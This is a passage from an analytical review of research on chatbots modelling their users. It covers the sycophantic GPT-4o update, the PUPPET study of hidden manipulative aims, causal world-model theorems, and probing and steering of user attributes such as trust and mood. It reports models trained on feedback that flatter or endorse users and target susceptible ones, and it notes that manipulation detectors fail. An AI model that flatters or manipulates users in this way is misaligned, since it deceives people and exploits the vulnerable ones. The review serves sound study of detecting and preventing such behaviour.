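*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies reinforcement learning for empathetic conversation. When the model can see what type of user it has, training produces targeting like that in therapy-talk. When the type is hidden, which is the normal case in this kind of training, the model can still tell which users are at fault in a situation, but it becomes more likely to endorse users in general, even those who explicitly ask for the opposite. Hiding the cues therefore prevents targeting but does not make the feedback safe to optimise.

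### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 involved real users, but the published account attributes its sycophancy only partly to their feedback. In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the feedback signal, changes to memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy together. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified it, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

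The checks before release failed much as in case B, where users rated the worse behaviour higher. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that wins approval by agreeing with people will do well on these measures, and these users did like it. OpenAI's other behavioural evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision the wrong call.

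OpenAI's posts describe a general shift towards agreement and no special treatment of susceptible users. This is closer to the lowered threshold in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* than to targeting. The pre-release tests used aggregate figures, so they could not have shown whether a minority fared worse than the rest. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily in the feedback it uses. That would address one source of gameable feedback that Williams and colleagues list, which is that users rate a reply before its bad effects appear.

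### How well can a model predict who will be swayed?

To target real people, a system has to recognise the susceptible ones without a note identifying them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how difficult this is. Its 1,035 participants, recruited in the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

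The PUPPET study randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four, GPT-4o had instructions to pursue a hidden aim using manipulative tactics. The aim was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial. The other two had no hidden aim. In half the conditions, GPT-4o also received a profile of the participant, based on a questionnaire about demographics, personality and values. Participants learned about the hidden aims afterwards.

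Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other across all six conditions, including those without manipulation. Much of this movement cancels out, and the standardised effect of 0.148 that Shen and colleagues report corresponds to a net shift of only about three points. Still, the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high in the conditions with a hidden harmful aim. A smaller replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same average movement. Neither study measured whether the changes lasted.

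Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the statement, the initial rating and the full conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, or from 0.36 to 0.44 when calculated on ranks. GPT-4o did best, with a root-mean-square error of about 20 points. Predicting no change for anyone would have given an error of about 23 points, judging by the published spread of the changes.

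Adding the participant's profile did not consistently improve the predictions. It raised the correlation for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 0.38 to 0.42, left Gemini-2.0-Flash's almost unchanged and slightly lowered the other two models'. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, at 0.54, when the persuader had both a harmful aim and a profile. Shen and colleagues think more overt persuasion may be easier to interpret.

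Existing methods for detecting manipulation did much worse. Shen and colleagues ran GPT-4o with prompts from earlier work that scored conversations for things like truthfulness, deception and manipulative tactics. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14. The detectors may still recognise manipulation, since manipulative conversations don't always change people's minds and honest ones sometimes do. But a developer cannot use their scores to tell which users a chatbot has swayed. In experiments in the United States, Britain and India, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from their effect on people's beliefs and behaviour.

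Predicting a belief change also differs from estimating susceptibility. The models in PUPPET read the finished conversation, including the participant's reactions, whereas a chatbot targeting someone has to judge them before it chooses its reply. Some of the correlation may come from the initial rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up. And because each participant had only one conversation, the study cannot separate a lasting trait from the effect of a particular topic or argument. On the other hand, the PUPPET models were not trained for this task, while the chatbots in therapy-talk had many rounds of feedback from which to learn which cues mattered.

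As a rough calculation, suppose that users' susceptibility and a chatbot's estimates of it both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4, which is generous given the differences just described. If the chatbot selects the 2 per cent of users with the highest estimates, about 12 per cent of them will be among the most susceptible 2 per cent. That is six times better than chance but far below the 40 per cent at which flattery began to earn more approval than honesty in case A, so the chatbot would do better by being honest with all the users it selected.

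The threshold in case A was high because flattery halved approval among users who were not susceptible. If flattery lowered their approval only from 0.80 to 0.75, it would raise expected approval whenever a user had more than about an 8 per cent chance of being susceptible. The same rough estimate would then be good enough for targeting.

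## Must a capable agent learn a model of people, and can its behaviour reveal it?

Williams and colleagues showed that trained chatbots can treat gameable users differently, but they did not show whether the models had learned anything as general as susceptibility. Two theorems from Google DeepMind give conditions under which any agent that performs well enough must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training. Their proofs also contain procedures for recovering that knowledge from the agent's choices. If users count as part of the environment, an analyst could in principle recover some of the agent's learned model of people without looking inside the network.

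*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep choosing well when their environment changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals in a fixed environment.

### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt use a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. A *shift* changes one or more variables, each by a rule that uses no other variable, for example by fixing the variable's value or reversing it. Random mixtures of these changes also count as shifts, as does hiding some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which shift has happened and must choose without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment, and who cannot learn its effects by making random decisions and watching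 the results.

If an agent chooses optimally under all these shifts, its policies determine the whole causal graph over the variables that affect the utility, and all the probabilities in it. This includes variables the agent never observes. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

*Regret* is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the highest expected utility available. If regret never exceeds a small amount δ, the policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Every arrow in the approximate graph is also in the true graph, but arrows for weak effects may be missing.

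The proof depends on finding the shift at which the agent's choice changes. In Case A, for example, 2 per cent of users were susceptible to flattery, and flattery earned more approval than honesty once a user's chance of being susceptible exceeded 40 per cent. An analyst who knows the approval rates but not the 2 per cent could hide the users' personal details from the chatbot and tell it that a fraction q of its users are ordinary, while someone has made the rest susceptible. The chatbot should be honest when q is 1 and flatter when q is 0. An optimal chatbot switches at q = 0.612, where 40 per cent of all users are susceptible. The analyst knows that 38.8 per cent of users were made susceptible, so the other 1.2 points must come from the ordinary users, which means 2 per cent of them are susceptible. A chatbot that switched at 0.667 would be acting as if that figure were 10 per cent.

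When the personal details are visible, the same method shows how strongly the chatbot links the cue to the trait. In case A, an optimal chatbot would start to flatter users who show the cue once about 0.7 per cent of all users were susceptible. That threshold is optimal only if the cue is about 90 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest, as it is in this case.

Richens and Everitt extend this to larger graphs by working backwards from the utility, solving first for the variables that affect it directly, then for the causes of those variables, and so on. They tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables, and the recovered graphs and probabilities became less accurate as regret increased.

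The conclusion depends heavily on the agent doing well under many shifts. In case A, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets only 0.007 less approval than the best policy, so it can ignore susceptibility and still have almost no regret. If half the users were susceptible, the same policy would get 0.55 approval and the best one about 0.82. A chatbot therefore has to use what the cue indicates to be near-optimal in both populations, but it doesn't need to if its developer trains and tests it only on the original one.

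The theorem also assumes that the decision cannot influence any variable that affects the utility. Case A satisfies this assumption, but case B does not, because the reply affects mood, which in turn affects the rating. So the proof doesn't cover situations in which a chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on a user's state of mind. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these situations, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof, but they don't prove that it does.

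### Pursuing many goals

The 2025 theorem does cover decisions that change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the state completely, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It accepts goals such as reaching a certain state next, reaching it eventually, completing a sequence of such steps, or completing either of two sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. (Here δ is a fraction, not an amount of utility.)

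A hypothetical chatbot pursues whatever goal an analyst gives it. In case B, an alarming opening distresses a user with probability 0.7 and a plain one with probability 0.2. The analyst wants to know what effect the chatbot predicts the alarming opening will have.

A simple test is to reward the chatbot first when the user ends up distressed, then when the user ends up calm. If the chatbot opens with alarm in the first version and plainly in the second, it is acting as if alarm is at least as likely as the plain opening to cause distress. But it would make the same choices whether its probabilities of distress for the two openings were 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.31 and 0.30.

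Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities themselves by offering the agent a series of bets. For the chatbot, the procedure would go like this:

1. The analyst picks a starting state (a calm user), an action (the alarming opening), an outcome (distress) and a number of trials, say 100.
2. The analyst sets a goal that the chatbot can meet in two ways. It can open with alarm to 100 calm users and have *at most k* of them become distressed, or do the same and have *more than k* become distressed. It has to make a different first move for each, so the first move shows which bet it has taken.
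3. The analyst repeats the question with larger values of k until the chatbot switches to "at most k".
4. The analyst subtracts a half from that value of k and divides by the number of trials.

The best bet changes at the median number of distressed users, which is 70 here. An optimal chatbot therefore switches at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695. The same questions about the plain opening give 0.195, so the chatbot is acting as if alarming wording raises the chance of distress by 0.5. The analyst needs only the first move each time, so nobody has to be distressed. A binary search reduces the hundred questions to about seven.

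If p is the true probability, the error satisfies

|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A bet on 100 trials has n = 201 steps. For p = 0.7, the error is then at most 0.046 for an optimal agent and 0.065 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as it could must have learned the probability to within 0.05 if it can manage bets on 840 trials. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term in δ/√n and one in 1/n.

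The bound is less informative about rare outcomes. If a message affected 2 per cent of users, the permitted error with 100 trials would be 0.014, which is 70 per cent of the true value of 0.02. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited skill or horizon need not learn low-probability transitions at all. The guarantee is therefore weakest for effects on a small minority of users, and the harmful effects in case A were of this kind.

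Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal at all its goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of what its actions lead to. The proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be worked out from the choices. Training on ratings of single replies is close to this case. Success at it doesn't prove that a chatbot has learned how its messages change moods, though it may have learned this from human writing.

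The result concerns goals that an agent either meets or misses. A chatbot that responded sensibly to graded rewards would reveal more in one step. Suppose it earned one point for a distressed user but lost points for using the alarming opening. The largest loss it accepted would show the difference it assumes between the two openings, which is half a point in case B.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well when average regret was low. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit learned model that the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore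 shows that behaviour can reveal a model an agent already has, in an environment far simpler than a conversation.

### Do people fit the assumptions?

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that see the whole state, but a chatbot sees only what a user writes. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. The 2024 theorem allows hidden variables, so it fits a variable like susceptibility better.

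In both procedures, however, the analyst has to supply the variables. Richens and Everitt assume that the analyst knows the full list, as well as the utility function. In the betting procedure, the analyst chooses the state, the action and the outcome to ask about. A designer who has never thought of susceptibility will not ask about it. The 2024 theorem can thus support the claim that a very adaptable agent's policy contains a variable its designer left out, but the designer cannot use the theorem's procedure to find out which variable it is.

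Psychological variables are also hard to change one at a time. An analyst can tell a chatbot that half its users are susceptible and record its reply. But checking that the reply is near-optimal, as the 2024 theorem requires, would take users in whom an experimenter had changed only susceptibility. Mood is easier to influence, but a frightening story or a sad film may also affect a person's attention and trust.

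Past conversations are a poor substitute because, if a chatbot mostly used alarming openings with people who arrived worried, the records would mix the effect of the opening with the users' existing mood. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) studies a similar problem in simulated coordination tasks, where the hidden intentions of several agents influence their recorded actions. Replacing some of the actions with random ones made it possible to separate how the environment works from what the agents intended, and errors in the recovered causal structure fell as the share of random actions grew. A developer could likewise randomise a chatbot's openings to learn how they affect distress and ratings, but isolating the effect of distress itself would still require intervening directly on mood, as in case B.

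People also change during a conversation. The betting procedure assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed across all 100 trials. This is reasonable for 100 different users, but a user who has been alarmed by a chatbot ten times is unlikely to react to the eleventh alarm the same way as to the first.

Even a perfect result might not settle the direction of some causal arrows. Suppose a message makes users distressed and distrustful at the same step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which of two such simultaneous changes causes the other. Adapting to new environments does require knowing this, so it takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

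Real chatbots may not meet the competence requirement either. A safety-trained model may refuse a goal that involves distressing people, which counts as complete failure at that goal under the theorem. The simulated agents also failed at some goals, but a chatbot would refuse exactly the questions the analyst needs answered. The model could have learned a great deal about how to upset people without this test revealing any of it.

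Finally, both theorems concern how the environment actually works, whereas an incentive analysis often needs the system's beliefs, true or not. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than that the agent succeeds in the real world. The same procedure returns that model, with the same error bound. If the chatbot wrongly believed that alarm distresses nine users in ten, it would switch near k = 90, revealing the mistake to the analyst. However, this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that one exists.

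### Information in the policy and variables in the network

Richens and Everitt describe the policy of a sufficiently robust agent as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Someone who knew the policy under every shift could calculate the model from it, but the agent need not perform that calculation or store the result. In the example above, the analyst worked out the 2 per cent from the point where the chatbot switched. The analyst could get the same figure from a vast table that listed the best reply for every user under every shift, even if the table had no entry for susceptibility.

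The favourite-colour experiment by Williams and colleagues illustrates the difference between targeting and robustness. A chatbot that has learned to encourage people who like red does well as long as the gameable users are the ones who like red. If someone reassigned the colours and told the chatbot, it would need to know what red had indicated to keep doing well. The experiment didn't test this, so the 2024 theorem gives no reason to think the chatbot had learned more than the colour cue.

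The 2025 theorem has the same limit. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses one to plan. A network's activations produce its choices, so they must carry this information too, but the proof doesn't show that the information is stored in one place or in a form that a probe could read. Behaviour can also reveal less than an agent knows. An agent might know how users react but plan badly, and probing its activations could then find knowledge that the betting procedure misses.

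The policy is enough for some purposes. For instance, an analyst can study response incentives without knowing how a network represents the variable. But a developer can monitor or suppress the chatbot's estimate of susceptibility only if the network contains an identifiable estimate.

### What a text reveals about its author

Neither theorem guarantees that a present-day chatbot has learned about any particular trait, so researchers have to test for traits directly. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post from the MATS research training programme, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, for demographic traits. It gave the model dating-profile essays that OKCupid users had written in 2012 and asked it to name each writer's gender, sexuality, education, ethnicity or age group. The essays averaged 300 words, and most experiments used 300 profiles.

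The post evaluated the model's probabilities with a *Brier score*, which here runs from 0 for perfect predictions to 2 for the worst possible. The baseline always predicted the population proportions. The last column shows the scores after the researchers corrected the model's over- and underconfidence.

| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | Corrected Brier |
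|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (30 and under, or over) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

GPT-3.5 clearly beat the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity. On age and sexuality, its uncorrected probabilities were worse than the baseline's but improved greatly after correction. This suggests that the model had got some information from the essays but expressed it with the wrong confidence. A chatbot that learns from feedback might get a similar correction wherever its misjudgements lead to less approval.

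Explicit clues explain little of the result for gender, since removing profiles that contained words indicating the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90 to 88 per cent. The researchers worried that the old profiles might have been in the training data, so they tried newer student essays on set topics. Accuracy on gender fell to 80 per cent, though these essays also say less about their authors.

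These figures are dated, since GPT-3.5 is far behind current models. In a brief comparison, the post unexpectedly found no clear gain from a GPT-4 model. It also cites *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues that tested several models on Reddit posts and found that larger ones consistently inferred more.

The post describes personality, beliefs and credulity as more important than demographics, but it does not measure them because suitable data were lacking. The much newer PUPPET study by Shen and colleagues comes closer to measuring susceptibility, though its models predicted belief changes from finished conversations, not in advance.

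*Language Models Model Us* also proposes a measure that doesn't start from a list of traits. The measure treats a model as understanding a user to the extent that it predicts the user's words, so an analyst could track how quickly the model's average surprise at those words falls during a conversation. A fall would show that the model was learning something about the person, but not whether that was their mood, their credulity or just their vocabulary.

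## What can probes with a fixed list of attributes show about a model's picture of its user?

A researcher can train a probe to test whether a model has learned a particular attribute of its user. The probe gives a definite answer about that attribute but no information about anything the researcher didn't think to list.

### Four demographic traits

A 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues took this approach with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The researchers chose four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, which produced roughly 3,000 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. They then trained linear probes on these conversations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the activations, and a conversation's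 position along that direction gives the estimate of the attribute.

Each attribute had two probes. A *reading probe* uses the activations after a prompt that asks the model about the user. A *control probe* uses the activations at the end of the user's message, without any such question. The reading probes were right in 94 to 98 per cent of conversations and the control probes in 91 to 96 per cent.

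Chen and colleagues used the control probes to steer the chatbot. They also built a prototype dashboard that lets users see and change the chatbot's estimates of them during the conversation. A user wrongly classified as a teenager could see the error and correct it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open chatbots. They used *causal mediation analysis* to split the influence of a user's attributes on the reply into two steps. First they used probes to measure how the attributes in the input change the model's activations. Then they edited the activations and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed. The edits had the same effect on the replies as stating the information about the user in the prompt. When they gradually raised the model's estimate of a user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested also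 changed gradually.

Chen and colleagues note that the analysis is delicate because the cues are subtle and mixed up with other variables. For example, older users may ask about different things than teenagers, so a chatbot's replies to the two groups would differ even if the chatbot had no estimate of anyone's age. Editing the activations while keeping the request the same avoids this problem.

The simulated users are another weakness. To check whether the probes would work on real people, Chen and colleagues applied them to Reddit comments and compared the results with the gender the writers had reported. The probes were 89.5 per cent accurate without any further training.

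### What the words alone reveal

A probe can reach high accuracy even if the model hasn't formed a picture of the user. A model computes its activations from the conversation, so if the words plainly reveal the user's age, the activations will probably carry that information whether or not the model uses it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the best score anyone could reach from some simple part of the input, such as word counts. The *ceiling* is the best score anyone could reach from the full input. Activations can't contain more information about the user than the conversation does, so no probe can really beat the ceiling. The gap between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

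share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, a probe that scores 0.75 is halfway between them. If the floor is 0.75, the same score is no evidence that the model has inferred anything beyond what the simple input reveals.

A low score can also be misleading. In a simulated task for which Garg could calculate both reference points exactly, a change in the data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had also fallen, because the new data contained less information, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the headroom. Similarly, if users' messages reveal little about their susceptibility, even a probe that recovers everything available will score low.

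Garg calculated floors for the four user attributes from the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, using a classifier based only on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters.

| Attribute | Word counts, whole conversation | Word counts, user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
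| Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the word-count classifier, and every control probe scores below the classifier. Word counts from the user's turns alone do about as well as those from the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the simulated users wrote. Some of these cues reflect the style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90.

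The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor refute that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The simulated users had been written to show the attribute, so even a perfect probe for age could have beaten the word-count baseline by only two percentage points. Garg concludes that a real test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away.

Garg's reanalysis of a different set of probes, which separate true statements from false ones, gives a clearer result. Marks and Tegmark had trained these probes on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where they scored 0.97. A word-count classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.49, no better than chance. The wording that marks a false comparison doesn't help identify a false translation, so the activations must contain something more general.

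The Reddit test has a similar structure, since the probes were trained on simulated users and worked on real ones. We would need the score of a word-count classifier trained on the same simulated users to judge how much of the 89.5 per cent comes from wording. This check is stricter than removing texts with explicit clues, as *Language Models Model Us* did, because a word-count classifier uses every word, including those nobody would think of as a clue.

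For a rare trait like susceptibility, the floor can be very high. In case A, 2 per cent of users are susceptible, so a classifier that labels nobody susceptible is right 98 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 users, a classifier that flags everyone who shows the cue misses 20 susceptible users and wrongly flags 98 others, so it is right 98.8 per cent of the time. If the cue is the only evidence of the trait in a conversation, 98.8 per cent is both the floor and the ceiling. A probe score of 98.8 per cent would not show whether the model represents susceptibility or only registers the cue.

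### Why steering is separate evidence

Steering tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, which Garg's comparison does not. A word-count classifier may match a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't provide a direction in the activations along which a researcher could push. If a researcher pushes along the age direction, leaves the text unchanged, and gets the replies that the model would give an older user, then the replies must depend on something along that direction, however easy it was to guess the user's age from the words. Garg's comparison therefore doesn't undermine the steering results of Chen and colleagues.

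Steering a model hard enough in almost any direction will disturb its output, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions. The chosen direction may also combine the intended attribute with others. If the simulated wealthy users also wrote more formally, a push towards "wealthy" might change the replies because it also pushes towards formality. Even a result without these problems would show only that the model's output depends on the attribute, not that training rewarded the dependence.

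### Using the model's own answers as labels

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on the attributes assigned to the simulated users. But a chatbot acts on its assumptions about a user, which may be wrong. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's *revealed beliefs* as labels. These are the assumptions about the user, true or false, that show in the model's answers to follow-up questions.

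They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The conversations came from two collections, one of real chats and a slightly larger one of adversarial prompts. The method has four steps:

1. **Elicit the beliefs.** The researchers show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user is sceptical or trusting of AI. They record the probability the model gives to each option. Because models can be sensitive to the order of the options, they ask each question in several versions, rotate the options and average the results.
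2. **Compress.** They run the model on the conversation without any question and take the activations at the last position in one layer, which are 4,096 numbers. A matrix A turns these into 128 numbers, called the user vector.
3. **Write.** A second copy of the model gets a question but not the conversation. A matrix B turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers add these to the copy's activations in the same layer.
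4. **Train.** They compare the copy's answers with those from the first step and adjust A and B to reduce the difference. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If h is the copy's activations and c is the activations from the conversation, the copy continues its computation from h + BAc. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much the copy's answer b̂ differs from the model's belief b. It is the sum of b × log(b/b̂) over the options, and it is zero only when the two agree. If there are two options, and the model gives "trusting" a probability of 0.8 while the copy gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19.

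The copy never sees the conversation, so anything it needs to reproduce the beliefs has to come through the 128 numbers. The reading probes take their activations after a question about the user, so the model might have estimated someone's age only because it was asked. The user vector partly addresses this doubt because it comes from activations that precede any question. However, it may contain only information from which the copy's later layers compute an estimate, rather than the estimate itself.

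Holmov and colleagues chose 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight are:

- trust in AI
- tolerance of errors by AI
- style of interaction
- intent
- complexity of reasoning
- whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or persuasion
- perceived emotional state
- preferred kind of evidence

The emotional state can be neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited, so this list includes something like mood. Trust in AI and the wish for confirmation are probably the closest to susceptibility, but neither is the same thing. Someone may trust a chatbot because it has usually been right, and someone who distrusts chatbots may still fall for flattery.

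The compression loses little. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the 128 numbers predicted the model's top answer with 0.77 accuracy, compared with 0.80 for the full activations and 0.41 for random vectors. Word counts might also predict these answers, but Garg's objection has less force here because the label is the answer the model itself gave.

### Changing a belief

To steer the model, Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors for each of two groups, such as users the model takes to be sceptical and users it takes to be trusting. They converted the difference between the averages with matrix B and added the result to the model's activations. They tested 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations for each pair. The *flip rate* is the share of the model's multiple-choice answers that change under steering.

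| Model | Steering with the user vector | Steering with raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The learned matrix B accounts for part of the advantage. When the researchers replaced it with a random matrix of the same kind and changed nothing else, steering got worse for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B and for most pairs on the other two models.

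However, the test favours the user vector, because the two matrices were trained to change the answers to these questions, while steering with raw activations involved no such training. A flipped answer also shows only that the model describes the user differently, not that it would treat the user differently in an ordinary reply. For open-ended replies, Holmov and colleagues mostly give examples, such as a story with a different protagonist, but they also find that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the intent it infers.

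The intervention also affects attributes other than the intended one. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering one attribute flipped the answers about the other twelve at an average rate of 37 per cent. That is less than half the rate for the intended attribute, but more than the 21 per cent that raw-activation steering achieved on its own intended attribute. Some of this may be reasonable, since a user's education is evidence about their income. But a researcher who steers towards "trusting" and sees the replies change can't be sure that trust caused the change.

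Trust is particularly hard to isolate because the directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors, style of interaction and intent are almost the same. Their average cosine similarity is 0.91, where 1 would mean identical directions. The models appear to represent a trusting user in much the same way as a friendly or well-meaning one, so an analyst looking for susceptibility could find a polite expert and an easily led beginner at the same point on the "trust" direction. The training data may be partly responsible, because bad intent, hostility and distrust probably occur together in adversarial prompts. A variable called "trust" based on this direction would merge several attributes, as the "opinion" node does in case C.

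User vectors are also very similar from one conversation to the next. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average vector, they got a male European with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions came with high confidence. The variation around this default was similar in all three models. After rotating one model's vectors to line up with another's, the researchers could transfer a belief from one to the other in 53 to 54 per cent of the cases where the models had disagreed, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. Findings about one model's picture of its users may therefore partly apply to another model.

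### Stated cues and natural conversation

Researchers often create labelled data by adding a statement about the user to a prompt. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such data work in natural conversation. They prefaced ordinary tasks with short statements, for instance that the user has little money or doesn't trust answers from AI. They scored the probes with *macro-F1*, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.34 here.

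On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the explicit statements scored 0.99 on other prompts of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to predict the model's revealed beliefs. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements. On the other two models, the scores of probes trained on the explicit statements dropped similarly, from 0.98 to about 0.40.

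This could mislead anyone looking for a representation of user susceptibility in the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. A probe trained on the background notes from therapy-talk would probably separate susceptible users from the others almost perfectly, but fail on people whose susceptibility shows only in how they write.

The successful Reddit test by Chen and colleagues is not directly comparable with this result, though the two seem to conflict. The test covered only gender, and it checked the probes' readings against people's own reports rather than the model's beliefs. The probes were also trained on whole simulated conversations rather than a single sentence stating the attribute.

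### Whose mood is it?

Emotion is harder to interpret than age because an emotion in a conversation could belong to several things. A direction that responds to fear might represent the user's fear, frightening text regardless of who wrote it, or the tone of the assistant reply the model is about to write. Changing any of these could change the output, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show which one the direction represents.

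The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues includes tests that help to separate the three. To find a direction for each emotion, they had the model write stories about a character who feels it, without using the word for the emotion or any direct synonym. They then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. Leaving out the emotion words removes the most obvious wording cue, but a word-count classifier could probably still tell an angry story from a sad one by mentions of clenched fists or tears.

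The researchers then compared prompts with shared wording but different meanings. In one, a user writes that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for a big anniversary party in identical words. In the network's early layers, activity along the "happy" direction hardly differs between the two versions of the party description. In later layers it does differ, and the difference is pronounced just before the reply. Likewise, when a user names an emotion but says they are *not* feeling it, the early layers still respond to that emotion, but the later layers show almost no response. The later layers therefore represent an interpretation of the text and not just its vocabulary.

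To separate the user's tone from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts to which a good reply would have a different tone from the user's message. In one, the user dismisses weeks of sharp chest pain. Activations just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the reply's emotional content, while those at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59. An analyst who treated the activations just before the reply as a measure of the user's mood would mostly be measuring the tone the model was about to adopt.

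In the most informative test, the researchers independently varied the emotions of the two speakers in dialogues. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, almost perpendicular set for the emotions of the other speaker. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. The same directions appeared when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

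An analyst tracking the user's mood therefore has to use two sets of directions rather than a single one, switching from those for the present speaker to those for the other speaker when the chatbot starts to reply. The second set also seems to contain something of how the present speaker might react to the user's feelings, so it is not a pure measure of them.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to train a probe for a speaker's underlying mood, including moods the speaker hides or has no occasion to express. On dialogues it wasn't trained on, the probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the constructed dialogues,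 much as the probes trained on explicit statements had learned something that natural conversation didn't contain. The model may still represent a lasting mood in a form that a linear probe can't read.

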